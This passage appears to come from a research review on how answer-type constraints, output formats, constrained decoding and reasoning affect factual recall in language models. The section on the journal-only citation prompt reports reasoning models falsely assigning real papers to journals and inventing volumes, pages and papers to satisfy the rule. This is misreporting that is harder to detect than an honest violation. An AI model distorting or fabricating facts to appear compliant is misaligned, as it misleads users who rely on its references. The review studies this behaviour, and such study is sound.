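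To find out where the gain came from, the researchers used Wikidata's category hierarchy to assign each relation an answer type, which was the narrowest category that covered more than 80% of the correct answers. They then recorded the correct answer's rank among all candidates and its rank among candidates of the same type, which they call the in-type rank.

The right answer's rank within the type improved for 33.1% of the questions, stayed the same for 35.5% and got worse for 31.5%. The average of 1/rank within the type, which would be 1 if the right answer always came first, rose only from 0.491 to 0.494. The examples reordered the candidates within the type on nearly two thirds of the questions, but the improvements and declines almost cancelled out.

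The questions about employers show the difference best. With examples, the share of BERT's answers that were businesses rose by 99 percentage points, but the share that named the correct employer rose by only 12. Every employer answer that went from incorrect to correct also went from the wrong type to the right one. For the eight relations with the largest gains, this was true of 85% to 100% of the corrected answers.

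In the same study, Cao and colleagues also tested added knowledge by placing a retrieved paragraph before each question. Precision rose from 34.8% to 64.1% when the paragraph contained the answer and fell slightly, from 25.4% to 23.3%, when it didn't. Even with the answer masked, the paragraphs helped most when BERT could reconstruct the missing word from the rest of the text. Information about the particular fact produced a far larger gain than examples that conveyed only the answer type.

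Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, but left text-generating models for later work. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that five examples significantly improved factual recall in every language tested. This overall gain could come from typing, ranking or both, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result for BERT.

### How type and subject might add up inside a model

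Research on the internals of language models suggests why type information might help a model choose the right type of answer but do little to help it rank candidate answers. The relevant parts are *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current position, and *MLP layers*, which transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total at each position. The model turns the total at the last position into a score for every possible next token, and tokens with higher scores are more probable.

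Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured how much individual heads add directly to the score of each possible answer, and whether that contribution comes from the words for the subject or from the words for the relation. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they describe four sources of the answer:

- Subject heads read "The Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome.
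- Relation heads read "is in the country of" and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads read both parts and do both jobs.
- MLP layers at the last position also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

Italy wins because it gets support from both the subject and the relation. An invented example for Curie shows the arithmetic:

| Possible answer | Score from "was born in the city of" | Score from "Marie Curie" | Sum |
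|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Vienna | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| radium | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Neither column is enough. The relation alone cannot separate the three cities, and the subject alone would give "radium". The sum gives "Warsaw".

If an added instruction raised the score of every city by the same amount, it would push "radium" further down and leave "Warsaw" one point ahead of "Paris". That would be a softer version of the restriction formula, because the order of the cities would stay the same. In fact, the relation heads raised the scores of some cities more than others, and these were much the same cities whatever the subject was. Stronger type information could therefore also strengthen a bias towards certain cities. This is an inference from the additive account, because Chughtai and colleagues did not add type instructions to their prompts. But several of their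 relations already named the type, as in "plays the sport of", so some of the relation heads may have been responding to those words.

The paper's strongest evidence that subject and relation make separate contributions is that subject heads "misfire". Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promoted "basketball". For relation heads, replacing the output of the main ones with their output for other subjects did not reduce performance on average.

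The study used a small, handwritten set of facts and only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten. It mostly examined Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, with brief checks on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. Preliminary results suggested that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

Later work supports parts of this account. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to generate texts that produce nearly the same activity in a given attention head. What those texts share indicates what information the head carries. Of the 25 heads they examined in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, six almost always carried only the relation, five almost always carried information about the subject, and the rest varied with the input. The subject information often had little to do with the question. When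 a prompt asked who owned a product, one head carried only the information that the product was related to audio. Huang and colleagues consider these results consistent with the model adding up separate contributions, but 25 heads are too few to rule out other mechanisms.

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) looked for relation information in newer models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish five relations using the contributions of individual heads, with five examples of each relation. Its accuracy was about 90%, but fell to about 65% when it received only the part of the heads' contributions that came from the last token of the first-mentioned name. So the heads carry information about the relation, and much of it comes from elsewhere in the prompt. However, a classifier can detect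 information that the model never uses, so this experiment does not test whether the contributions add up to an answer.

Niwa and colleagues tested more directly whether effects add up, though they studied years rather than answer types. They found that a year affects the answer by two routes. It changes how the model represents the subject, and information about the year also reaches the last position directly. They blocked one route at a time and measured how far the right answer stayed ahead of an answer that was correct for another year. In three of the four models, the sum of the two routes' separate effects was within 5% of their joint effect. In the fourth, the sum fell 7% short.

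Besides promoting a group of possible answers, the relation changed which heads read information from the subject. When Niwa and colleagues removed what the most relation-sensitive heads had read from the subject, the model's top prediction changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% when they removed comparable contributions from randomly chosen heads. Chughtai and colleagues had allowed for some indirect influence of this kind, so the newer result qualifies their account without overturning it. If a type word such as "city" changes what the model reads from "Marie Curie", it could also change how the model ranks the cities.

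### Attention to the words that limit the answer

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, treat a factual question as a set of constraints and ask whether a model attends to them. They measured attention to the names in the question, such as the name of a basketball player whose year of birth the model had to give. Their measurements therefore don't show whether a model answers better when it attends to instructions such as "a city only".

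In tests of Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on more than 40,000 prompts, the models answered correctly more often when they attended more strongly to the name in the prompt. A simple classifier using only these attention weights predicted errors about as well as the probability the model assigned to its answer, and combining the two usually worked best.

The link between attention and accuracy may not be causal, because the researchers did not test whether increasing the attention improves accuracy. How often a name appeared in the training data probably affects both. The attention weights also predicted how well known a player was, and the models answered better about famous players. This is consistent with the view that success depends mainly on how much the model has learned about the subject, which naming the answer type does not change.

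Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower when fewer answers could satisfy a question. They asked for words with a given first and last letter, and the models failed more often when few English words fit. This is consistent with the guessing formula, because a candidate set removes wrong answers from consideration, while an additional condition in a question can make otherwise correct answers wrong.

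### Two rival explanations

One rival to the typing explanation of the gains is that a model may split its probability between different names for the same answer, which Holtzman and colleagues called *surface form competition* in 2021. Suppose a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of .20, "the Polish capital" .08 and "Paris" .22. The right city has .28 in total, but "Paris" is the most probable single reply.

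A filter on whole answers doesn't solve this problem. If the list contains only "Warsaw" and "Paris", the filter deletes the .08 instead of adding it to "Warsaw", and "Paris" still ranks first, .52 to .48. Putting the list in the prompt might help more, because it shows the model which name to use and might move the .08 to "Warsaw". Competing names are a plausible reason for some gains from prompts.

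Competing names for the same answer don't explain the main results well. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, every right answer was a single word in BERT's vocabulary, and most of the corrected answers had been of the wrong type. Another name for the same employer would have been the right type, a business. El Hamdani and colleagues' ablation supports this for Llama-3.1-70B, which gained mostly from the narrower list. The 8B model gained mostly from standard names and format, so competing names may matter more for that model.

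The other rival explanation is that any restriction might help. Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, set out to show that banning forms of "to be" makes models reason more explicitly. As a control, he also banned 20 filler words, such as "very", "really" and "just", which he expected to have no effect. He tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 130 problems in areas such as logic, cause and effect, and ethics.

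| Instruction | Accuracy, all trials | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| No added restriction | 83.0% | |
| No forms of "to be" | 86.7% | +3.7 |
| Advice on checking one's reasoning | 87.2% | +4.2 |
| No forms of "to have" | 88.0% | +5.0 |
| No filler words | 89.0% | +6.0 |

The control, a ban on filler words, had the largest effect. Jehu-Appiah suggests that any such restriction disrupts a model's tendency to produce fluent but shallow text, and that banning filler words does this with the least downside. He proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it does not fit every model. The ban helped Claude Sonnet 4 less than the other three instructions did. In the trials where GPT-4o-mini fully followed the instruction, its accuracy was slightly lower than without the ban.

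The finding is a good reason to include an irrelevant restriction as a control when testing type constraints. If "answer with a city" helps no more than "do not use the word very", the type is not the cause. But the finding is only weak evidence that the type doesn't explain gains on factual questions. The problems tested reasoning, not recall, and Jehu-Appiah predicts smaller benefits for recall. All five conditions had the same answer formats ("valid" or "invalid", or one of four letters), so the bans could affect only the reasoning before the answer. They would have no filler words to remove from a reply that is just a city name.

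El Hamdani and colleagues' ablation includes a control for whether constrained decoding helps merely by restricting the output. The decoder blocked tokens using either a list of all entities or a short list for each relation. If restriction alone helped, the benefit should have appeared with both lists, but most of the 70B model's gain came only with the short list. Instructions in words might still help merely by restricting the answer, especially with models that write out their reasoning before answering.

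## When does restricting the answer make it worse?

Restricting the answer can lower accuracy when no true answer fits the restriction, when a decoder commits to a bad first token, or when a required format limits the model's reasoning. A restriction stated in words can also fail because the model doesn't follow it.

Constrained decoding is safe in one idealised case. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, assume that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and that the decoder allows the right answer. Dividing by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, at every step gives

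new P(right answer) = old P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

Z is at most 1, so restricting the answer cannot make the right answer less likely, as long as the allowed list includes the right answer and the restriction doesn't change the reasoning. A wrong answer could still gain more probability than the right one.

### No true answer fits

In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, such as diffusion models and federated learning. The best-known papers on these topics mostly appeared at conferences, so the restriction to journals was hard to meet. The models had no search tool. The prompt required an author, year, title, journal, volume, issue and page range for every article, and did not allow blank fields or explanations. Each model answered once with reasoning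 on and once with it off (or, for Gemini, at the minimum setting). Twenty students looked up the references in Google Scholar.

| Share of 250 references | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation: a real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion: a real paper, falsely assigned to a journal | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
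| Fabrication: no such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real paper with accurate details, from a journal or not | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

Without reasoning, both models mostly broke the rule and named real conference papers. With reasoning, they followed it far more often but changed more facts to fit it. One reply attributed a NeurIPS conference paper on a forecasting model called Autoformer to an IEEE journal, with an invented volume number and page range. Fabrication rose in both models, but the increase was statistically significant only for Gemini. Of the 57 papers the models invented while reasoning, 25 were surveys, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

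The two models differed in overall accuracy. Reasoning raised the share of fully accurate references from GPT-5.2 and lowered it for Gemini.

Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions that are harder to detect. If the three kinds of error do not overlap, the remaining references were real journal articles, as the prompt asked, though some had wrong details. Reasoning also raised their share from about 12% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 49% for Gemini. The study had no condition without the journal rule, so it cannot show how many of the fabrications the rule caused.

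Forcing an answer type also removes "I don't know" as an option. Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace of an obscure chemist and gives "I don't know" a probability of .70, "Leeds" .12 and "York" .08. The remaining .10 goes to other replies that are not cities. A decoder that allows only cities raises "Leeds" to .60, which makes a weak guess look like a fairly confident answer. The instruction "Answer with a city only" has a milder effect, because the model can still output "I don't know", although that violates the instruction.

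The remedy is to let the model say it doesn't know, for example with "Answer with a city, or 'unknown' if you are not sure". If the decoder restricts output to a list of allowed answers, that list must also include "unknown". Niimi recommends offering this kind of option, but the experiment did not include a prompt that did so.

### The decoder commits too early

The example of Poland and Poltava showed that blocking one token at a time can push a model towards a different answer. This small tree, with invented probabilities for the Curie question, shows that the new answer can even be one that the model considered very unlikely:

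```
start
├─ "Pol"  .50
│    ├─ "and"   .98  →  Poland   .49   not a city
│    └─ "tava"  .02  →  Poltava  .01
├─ "War"  .30
│    └─ "saw"  1.00  →  Warsaw   .30
└─ other tokens  .20                   no city begins this way
```

At the first step, the decoder permits only "Pol" and "War", and rescaling raises their probabilities to .625 and .375. If it picks "Pol", it can only continue with "tava".

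| Answer | No restriction | Filter on whole names | Blocking token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | .49 | 0 | 0 |
| Warsaw | .30 | .97 | .375 |
| Poltava | .01 | .03 | .625 |

This is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, since the probability of "Warsaw" rises from .30 to .375, but "Poltava" rises much more and becomes the top answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this kind of decoding myopic and note that exact sampling from the filtered whole-answer probabilities is intractable in general. But with a short list of cities, software can score each complete name.

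Another way around this problem is to let the model answer freely and apply the list afterwards. *You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three open models that accept images. The models had to identify the bird species, flower, aircraft, car or dish in a photograph, and each of the seven image collections had between 100 and 1,486 possible answers. In the direct method, the prompt asked for only the name, and the decoder allowed only names on the list. In the two-step method, the model first answered in its own words. The same model then received that answer without the photograph, and constrained decoding picked the closest name on the list.

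| Average accuracy | Direct | Two steps, "name only" in the first | Two steps, open question in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5VL-7B | 39.5% | 49.1% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 37.0% | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| Intern3VL-8B | 17.1% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-step method with an open question gained 17.0, 8.5 and 6.9 points. When Qwen named the wrong bird, it still chose the right genus 64% of the time with this method, compared with 46% with direct decoding. Direct decoding had labelled one photograph of an ivory gull "Crested Auklet".

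Token blocking probably explains some of this. When the researchers dropped the request for a bare name but kept the decoder, Qwen identified only 0.9% of the birds, compared with 59.9% when it answered the same question freely and then mapped its answer to the list. The model was probably about to begin a sentence such as "The bird in this image is", but the decoder forced it to start with a species name.

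The methods also differ in their prompts as well as their decoding, since only the second step of the two-step method showed the model the list of names. When the researchers put the list in the first prompt too, the advantage on birds and flowers shrank to about 3 points or less for Qwen and Intern, though it was 21 to 33 points for Llama. When the first step asked for the name only, a third to just over half of the original gains remained, so the freedom to write a longer answer accounted for the rest.

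Restricting tokens can also restore lost accuracy. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this for four small open models. Yao and colleagues added a space after the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice prompts. On a set of common-sense questions, this lowered the exact-match accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 62.1% to 34.3% and that of Gemma 3 1B from 43.0% to 0%. Guessing would score well above zero, so the space had probably changed the form of Gemma's replies rather than their content. They then penalised every token outside the permitted set and added a sentence to the prompt listing the permitted answers. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy to 56.1% and Gemma's to over 40%.

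This is consistent with the results for images. The decoder mostly undid the harm from the stray space and rarely beat the score on clean prompts. Option letters are also single tokens, so no two options share a beginning and the Poltava problem cannot arise. Yao and colleagues warn that their method may work poorly for answers of several tokens, or when the permitted set does not match the right answer.

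### The format crowds out reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started a dispute about whether requiring formats such as JSON makes models reason worse. In one of its tasks, Last Letter, a model must join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". Llama 3 8B scored 70.1% on this task when prompted to answer in plain text and 28.0% when prompted to answer in JSON. On school mathematics problems, the same change lowered its score from 74.7% to 48.9%.

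Restricting the output format often improved accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of answers. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 medical diagnoses, its accuracy rose from 41.6% in plain text to 84.9% in JSON mode, a setting that makes the service return valid JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that the narrower choice of answers reduced errors.

One large drop in score came from the order of the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% on Last Letter in plain text but 1.8% in JSON mode, where every reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model therefore had to produce all four letters before writing any reasoning steps.

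In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding program Outlines, published Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt argued that Tam and colleagues had compared different prompts rather than different decoders. One of their JSON-mode prompts told the model to "use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. Scores also depended on how answers were extracted from the replies. On one set of recorded plain-text replies, a strict search pattern gave 35%, the second language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers gave 57%, and a looser search pattern gave 61%. Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained output scored slightly higher than unconstrained output on all three (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

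The company has an interest in that result, but an independent developer, Dylan Castillo, reproduced the general finding for Llama in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024). He found an exception with GPT-4o-mini on a task that involved tracking objects through a series of swaps. It scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% when the decoder enforced a JSON schema. The gap widened when the prompt included three worked examples, with scores of 92.7% and 65.9%. On the other two tasks, the methods scored about the same.

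Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Average accuracy across six open models and tests of mathematics, science and logic was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format in the prompt, and a better decoder could have recovered little of it.

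Shorter reasoning is a likely cause. In 71% of the pairs that Lee and colleagues compared, the formatted reply was shorter than the free one. Right answers turned wrong most often where the format had changed the reply's length most, in either direction. When the models answered freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second request, accuracy was significantly higher than with a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lower in only two. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a paper on small models, offers a related explanation: a model with fewer than 3 billion weights may need to write out partial results, and a rigid schema forces these into fields designed for software. The paper warns especially about wrong answers in a valid schema, since a format check will not catch them.

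The problem seems to have largely disappeared in newer commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues asked them to use a particular format. But when the decoder enforced XML, a format with labelled tags, GPT-5.4-nano still lost 59 points on mathematics because it filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of doing the calculation.

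Nguyen and colleagues show that a restriction can help when it applies only to extracting the final answer. Six models first reasoned in free text about Last Letter questions. A second model then extracted the final answer, either freely or with a decoder that allowed exactly four letters. The restriction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. This setup matches the conditions of their proof because the reasoning was the same in both cases.

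Most of these tasks require reasoning, so the losses may not apply to simple factual questions. Lee and colleagues found that format had a significant effect in only 7 of 48 comparisons on a set of graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told eight models to answer in clipped language and found that accuracy on yes/no and multiple-choice questions mostly did not fall. "Answer with a city only" therefore probably does little harm to accuracy when the model can recall the city in one step.

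Some of the apparent gains from short answers were not real either. Gemma 4 E4B scored 35.3 points higher on science and mathematics questions in the telegraphic style, but software could also extract an answer from 88% of its replies, up from 49%. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore do not count the higher score as an improvement in reasoning.

### The model ignores the constraint

A model can also give an answer of the right type and still ignore a condition in the question. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 everyday questions with two options each, in which a familiar association points to the wrong option. In one, a payroll office scans receipts, while a toll agency needs the original for a refund. When asked what to give payroll, a model chose the original instead of a copy. They also discuss the question of whether to walk or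 drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there.

| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 182 | 36.4% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so DeepSeek's result is poor for questions that state everything needed to answer them. Hu and colleagues explain the errors by how often each association occurs in the training text. In simplified form, their model is

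P(tempting answer) / P(right answer) ≈ (frequency of the tempting association / frequency of the right one) × (strength with which each association leads to its answer, as a ratio)

Text that links short distances with walking is more common than text about what a car wash requires. If it is common enough by comparison, the model gives the tempting answer even though the prompt contains the condition that rules it out. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers could not inspect the models' training data. They also designed the questions as traps, so the error rates do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

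The ignored conditions were practical requirements rather than answer types, but Hu and colleagues found similar errors on closed-book questions that offered two names as possible answers. Each of the 2,925 questions described a scientist with details that fitted both candidates, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. At a low reasoning setting, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors were on questions for which it had correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact, so limiting the answer to two names did not ensure that the model used that fact. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no error rate exceeded 3.4%.

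### A practical rule

These results support restricting only the final answer and always letting the model say that it doesn't know or that no option fits. A prompt asking for Curie's birthplace can let the model answer in its own words and then ask for a last line containing a city or "unknown". If software needs a name from a fixed list, a second request can match the free answer to the list, with "none of these" as an option. This extra step probably adds little when the options are single letters or when a recent commercial model already handles the format well. In JSON, the reasoning field should come before the answer field. If the question contains a condition, someone still has to check that the answer meets it.

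## Does asking for reasoning raise accuracy on factual questions?

Current models are usually more accurate on simple factual questions when they reason before answering, with gains ranging from less than 1 percentage point to about 15. For models that already reason by default, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raises accuracy by less than 1 point on average.

It is not obvious why reasoning should help on factual questions. A model adding several numbers can write down a partial sum and use it in the next step. But recalling Marie Curie's birthplace has no such steps, and writing more text doesn't add facts to the model's weights.

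### The earlier view

In 2024, the evidence mostly suggested that asking for reasoning helps with mathematics and logic but adds little on other tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions that contained an equals sign or whose replies did.

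These results show little about recall from memory. Most of the 20 datasets used multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and a multiple-choice question only requires a model to recognise the right answer. In the published comparisons, tasks that needed encyclopedic knowledge usually came with documents to read. Sprague and colleagues also prompted models to reason, but developers have since trained many models to reason before answering.

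### Switching reasoning on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman et al.) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without reasoning. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, so a difference in accuracy between the modes cannot come from a difference in stored facts. The models answered two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified has difficult questions on many subjects, while the questions from EntityQuestions are built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference, so small differences in wording mattered less than they would under exact match.

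Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets. The gain often grew as the number of samples rose towards 100, and reasoning nearly doubled pass@k in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning produces right answers that the model would almost never give otherwise, as well as favouring answers that were already likely.

They summarise the effect in a single number, Ω, which averages the relative gain over all values of k from 1 to 100 and gives larger values of k more weight:

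Ω = sum of [k × (pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / sum of all k

About half of Ω's weight falls on values of k above 70, so it mainly describes what a model can produce in many tries. Ω was higher for weaker models, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that these models have more knowledge they cannot reach directly. The formula also contributes to this pattern, because the same gain in points produces a higher Ω when the starting score is low.

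Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning raised accuracy more on complex questions than on simple ones. A larger gain on complex questions would be expected if reasoning worked by breaking questions into parts. SimpleQA-Verified labels each question by whether it needs several steps or some reasoning, and 903 of the 1,000 need only one step. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they could not rule out that the gain on complex questions was zero. There were too few complex questions for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that most of the benefit came from better recall.

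### Filler text in place of reasoning

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more text before the answer means more computation. To test whether this alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
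|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, filler seems to have produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. But no amount of filler matched real reasoning on Ω, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more when a model has many tries.

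The model might also do better in reasoning mode simply because it was trained on more examples of that mode. As a control, the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once, which kept the model in reasoning mode but gave it little extra computation. The model did consistently better when the phrase was repeated. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of filler, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

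One example asks in what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning, although its reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 after long filler, but gave a wrong answer after a single "Let me think." The extra computation appears to have been enough to correct the answer, though a model that samples its answers at random could also switch between neighbouring years by chance.

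Filler did not help older models in a 2023 test. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found that models could use rows of dots to solve two hard algorithmic tasks, but had difficulty learning to do so. Newer models seem to have gained this ability without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems that it had to answer without reasoning.

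In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens during the filler by asking two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?". Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 54% to about 72%. Filler before the question did not help, and scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones.

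When a question required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the researchers could read the first number from the model's internal state early in the filler and the second number later. The sum appeared just before the answer. They also copied the internal state at the filler positions from one Mozart-style question to another. With 100 dots as filler, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, so the copied state affected the output.

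These tasks combine recall with arithmetic, and filler may have helped mainly with the arithmetic. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, both facts were usually still readable and only the sum was missing. The effect also varied by model. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on a task about letters in names but nothing on addition. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is therefore better evidence that filler helps recall itself.

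### Recalled facts as cues

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the content of reasoning helps because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as one memory can bring up another in a person. They call this *factual priming* and tested it in five steps:

1. A second model listed the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning.
2. It removed facts that the question already contained.
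3. It removed statements that gave away either the right answer or the answer that Flash had chosen.
4. Flash answered again with only the remaining facts, either in place of its reasoning or in the prompt with reasoning off.
5. As a control, Flash also answered with meaningless text of the same length.

The facts did considerably better than the meaningless text in both versions, and recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with a short list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text.

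Step 3 removed a statement only if it linked the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear in another fact on the list and hint at the answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore repeated the test, with reasoning off, after removing every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less than the original list, but still clearly more than the meaningless text.

Their example of priming is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?". Without reasoning, Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave Flash the rest of the list with reasoning off, and it again named Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king. The other kings clearly helped, but this case is unusually favourable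 because, after nine kings, the model only has to continue the sequence. Facts about Curie's family don't lead to Warsaw so directly.

An earlier study, *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), offers some evidence from inside the model that writing out steps can strengthen recall. It used two-step questions such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" and identified the neurons that contributed most to recalling each of the two facts. In Llama 3 8B, these neurons were 9–11% less active on the two-step question than when the model answered about each fact separately. With chain of thought and worked examples, they were 7–13% more active. Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 38% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 1% for randomly chosen neurons. However, answering these questions also required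 working through the steps.

### False facts and spoiled answers

A model that uses its own recalled facts as cues can also get the answer wrong because some of those facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning traces for each question and used a model with web search to check every fact in them. They compared traces in which all the facts were correct with traces that contained at least one false fact.

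| Share of correct final answers | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Difficult questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so reasoning with false facts would precede wrong answers more often even if the false facts did no harm. To control for this, the researchers compared reasoning with and without false facts within each question, using only questions with at least 10 samples of each kind. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the line would have a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

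So false facts were still associated with worse answers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Some questions had only 10 samples of error-free reasoning, so their success rates are noisy, which flattens a fitted line even when there is no effect. The false fact also may not have caused the wrong answer, since a poor start to the reasoning could have led to both.

Gekhman and colleagues then simulated choosing answers by the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2% when they kept only reasoning that stated facts, and to 31.3% when they kept only reasoning whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. This method is impractical for most users, because anyone who can check every fact with a search engine could look up the answer instead. The researchers suggest training models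 to produce reasoning that states correct facts.

Reasoning also makes some answers worse, even when it raises average accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning corrected a wrong answer on 11.74% of the questions but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 7.50%, for a net gain of 4.24 percentage points. Across models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, reasoning corrected 10–12% of answers and made 5–8% wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because both modes sample answers at random and two runs in the same mode would also sometimes differ.

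In one case, the model correctly answered "Australia" without reasoning when asked which country administers Christmas Island, but with reasoning it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Wang and colleagues often found phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure" in reasoning that changed a right answer to a wrong one. They argue that when a model is uncertain about a fact, further reasoning produces no new evidence and can lead it to abandon the right answer.

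Predicting which questions a model will answer worse with reasoning is hard. Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to decide when Qwen3-8B should reason. With the classifier, the model averaged 26.6% accuracy across six question sets, lower than the 27.6% it achieved by always reasoning. They raised the average to 29.6% with training that compared answers to the same question with and without reasoning, and rewarded reasoning less when the direct answers were better.

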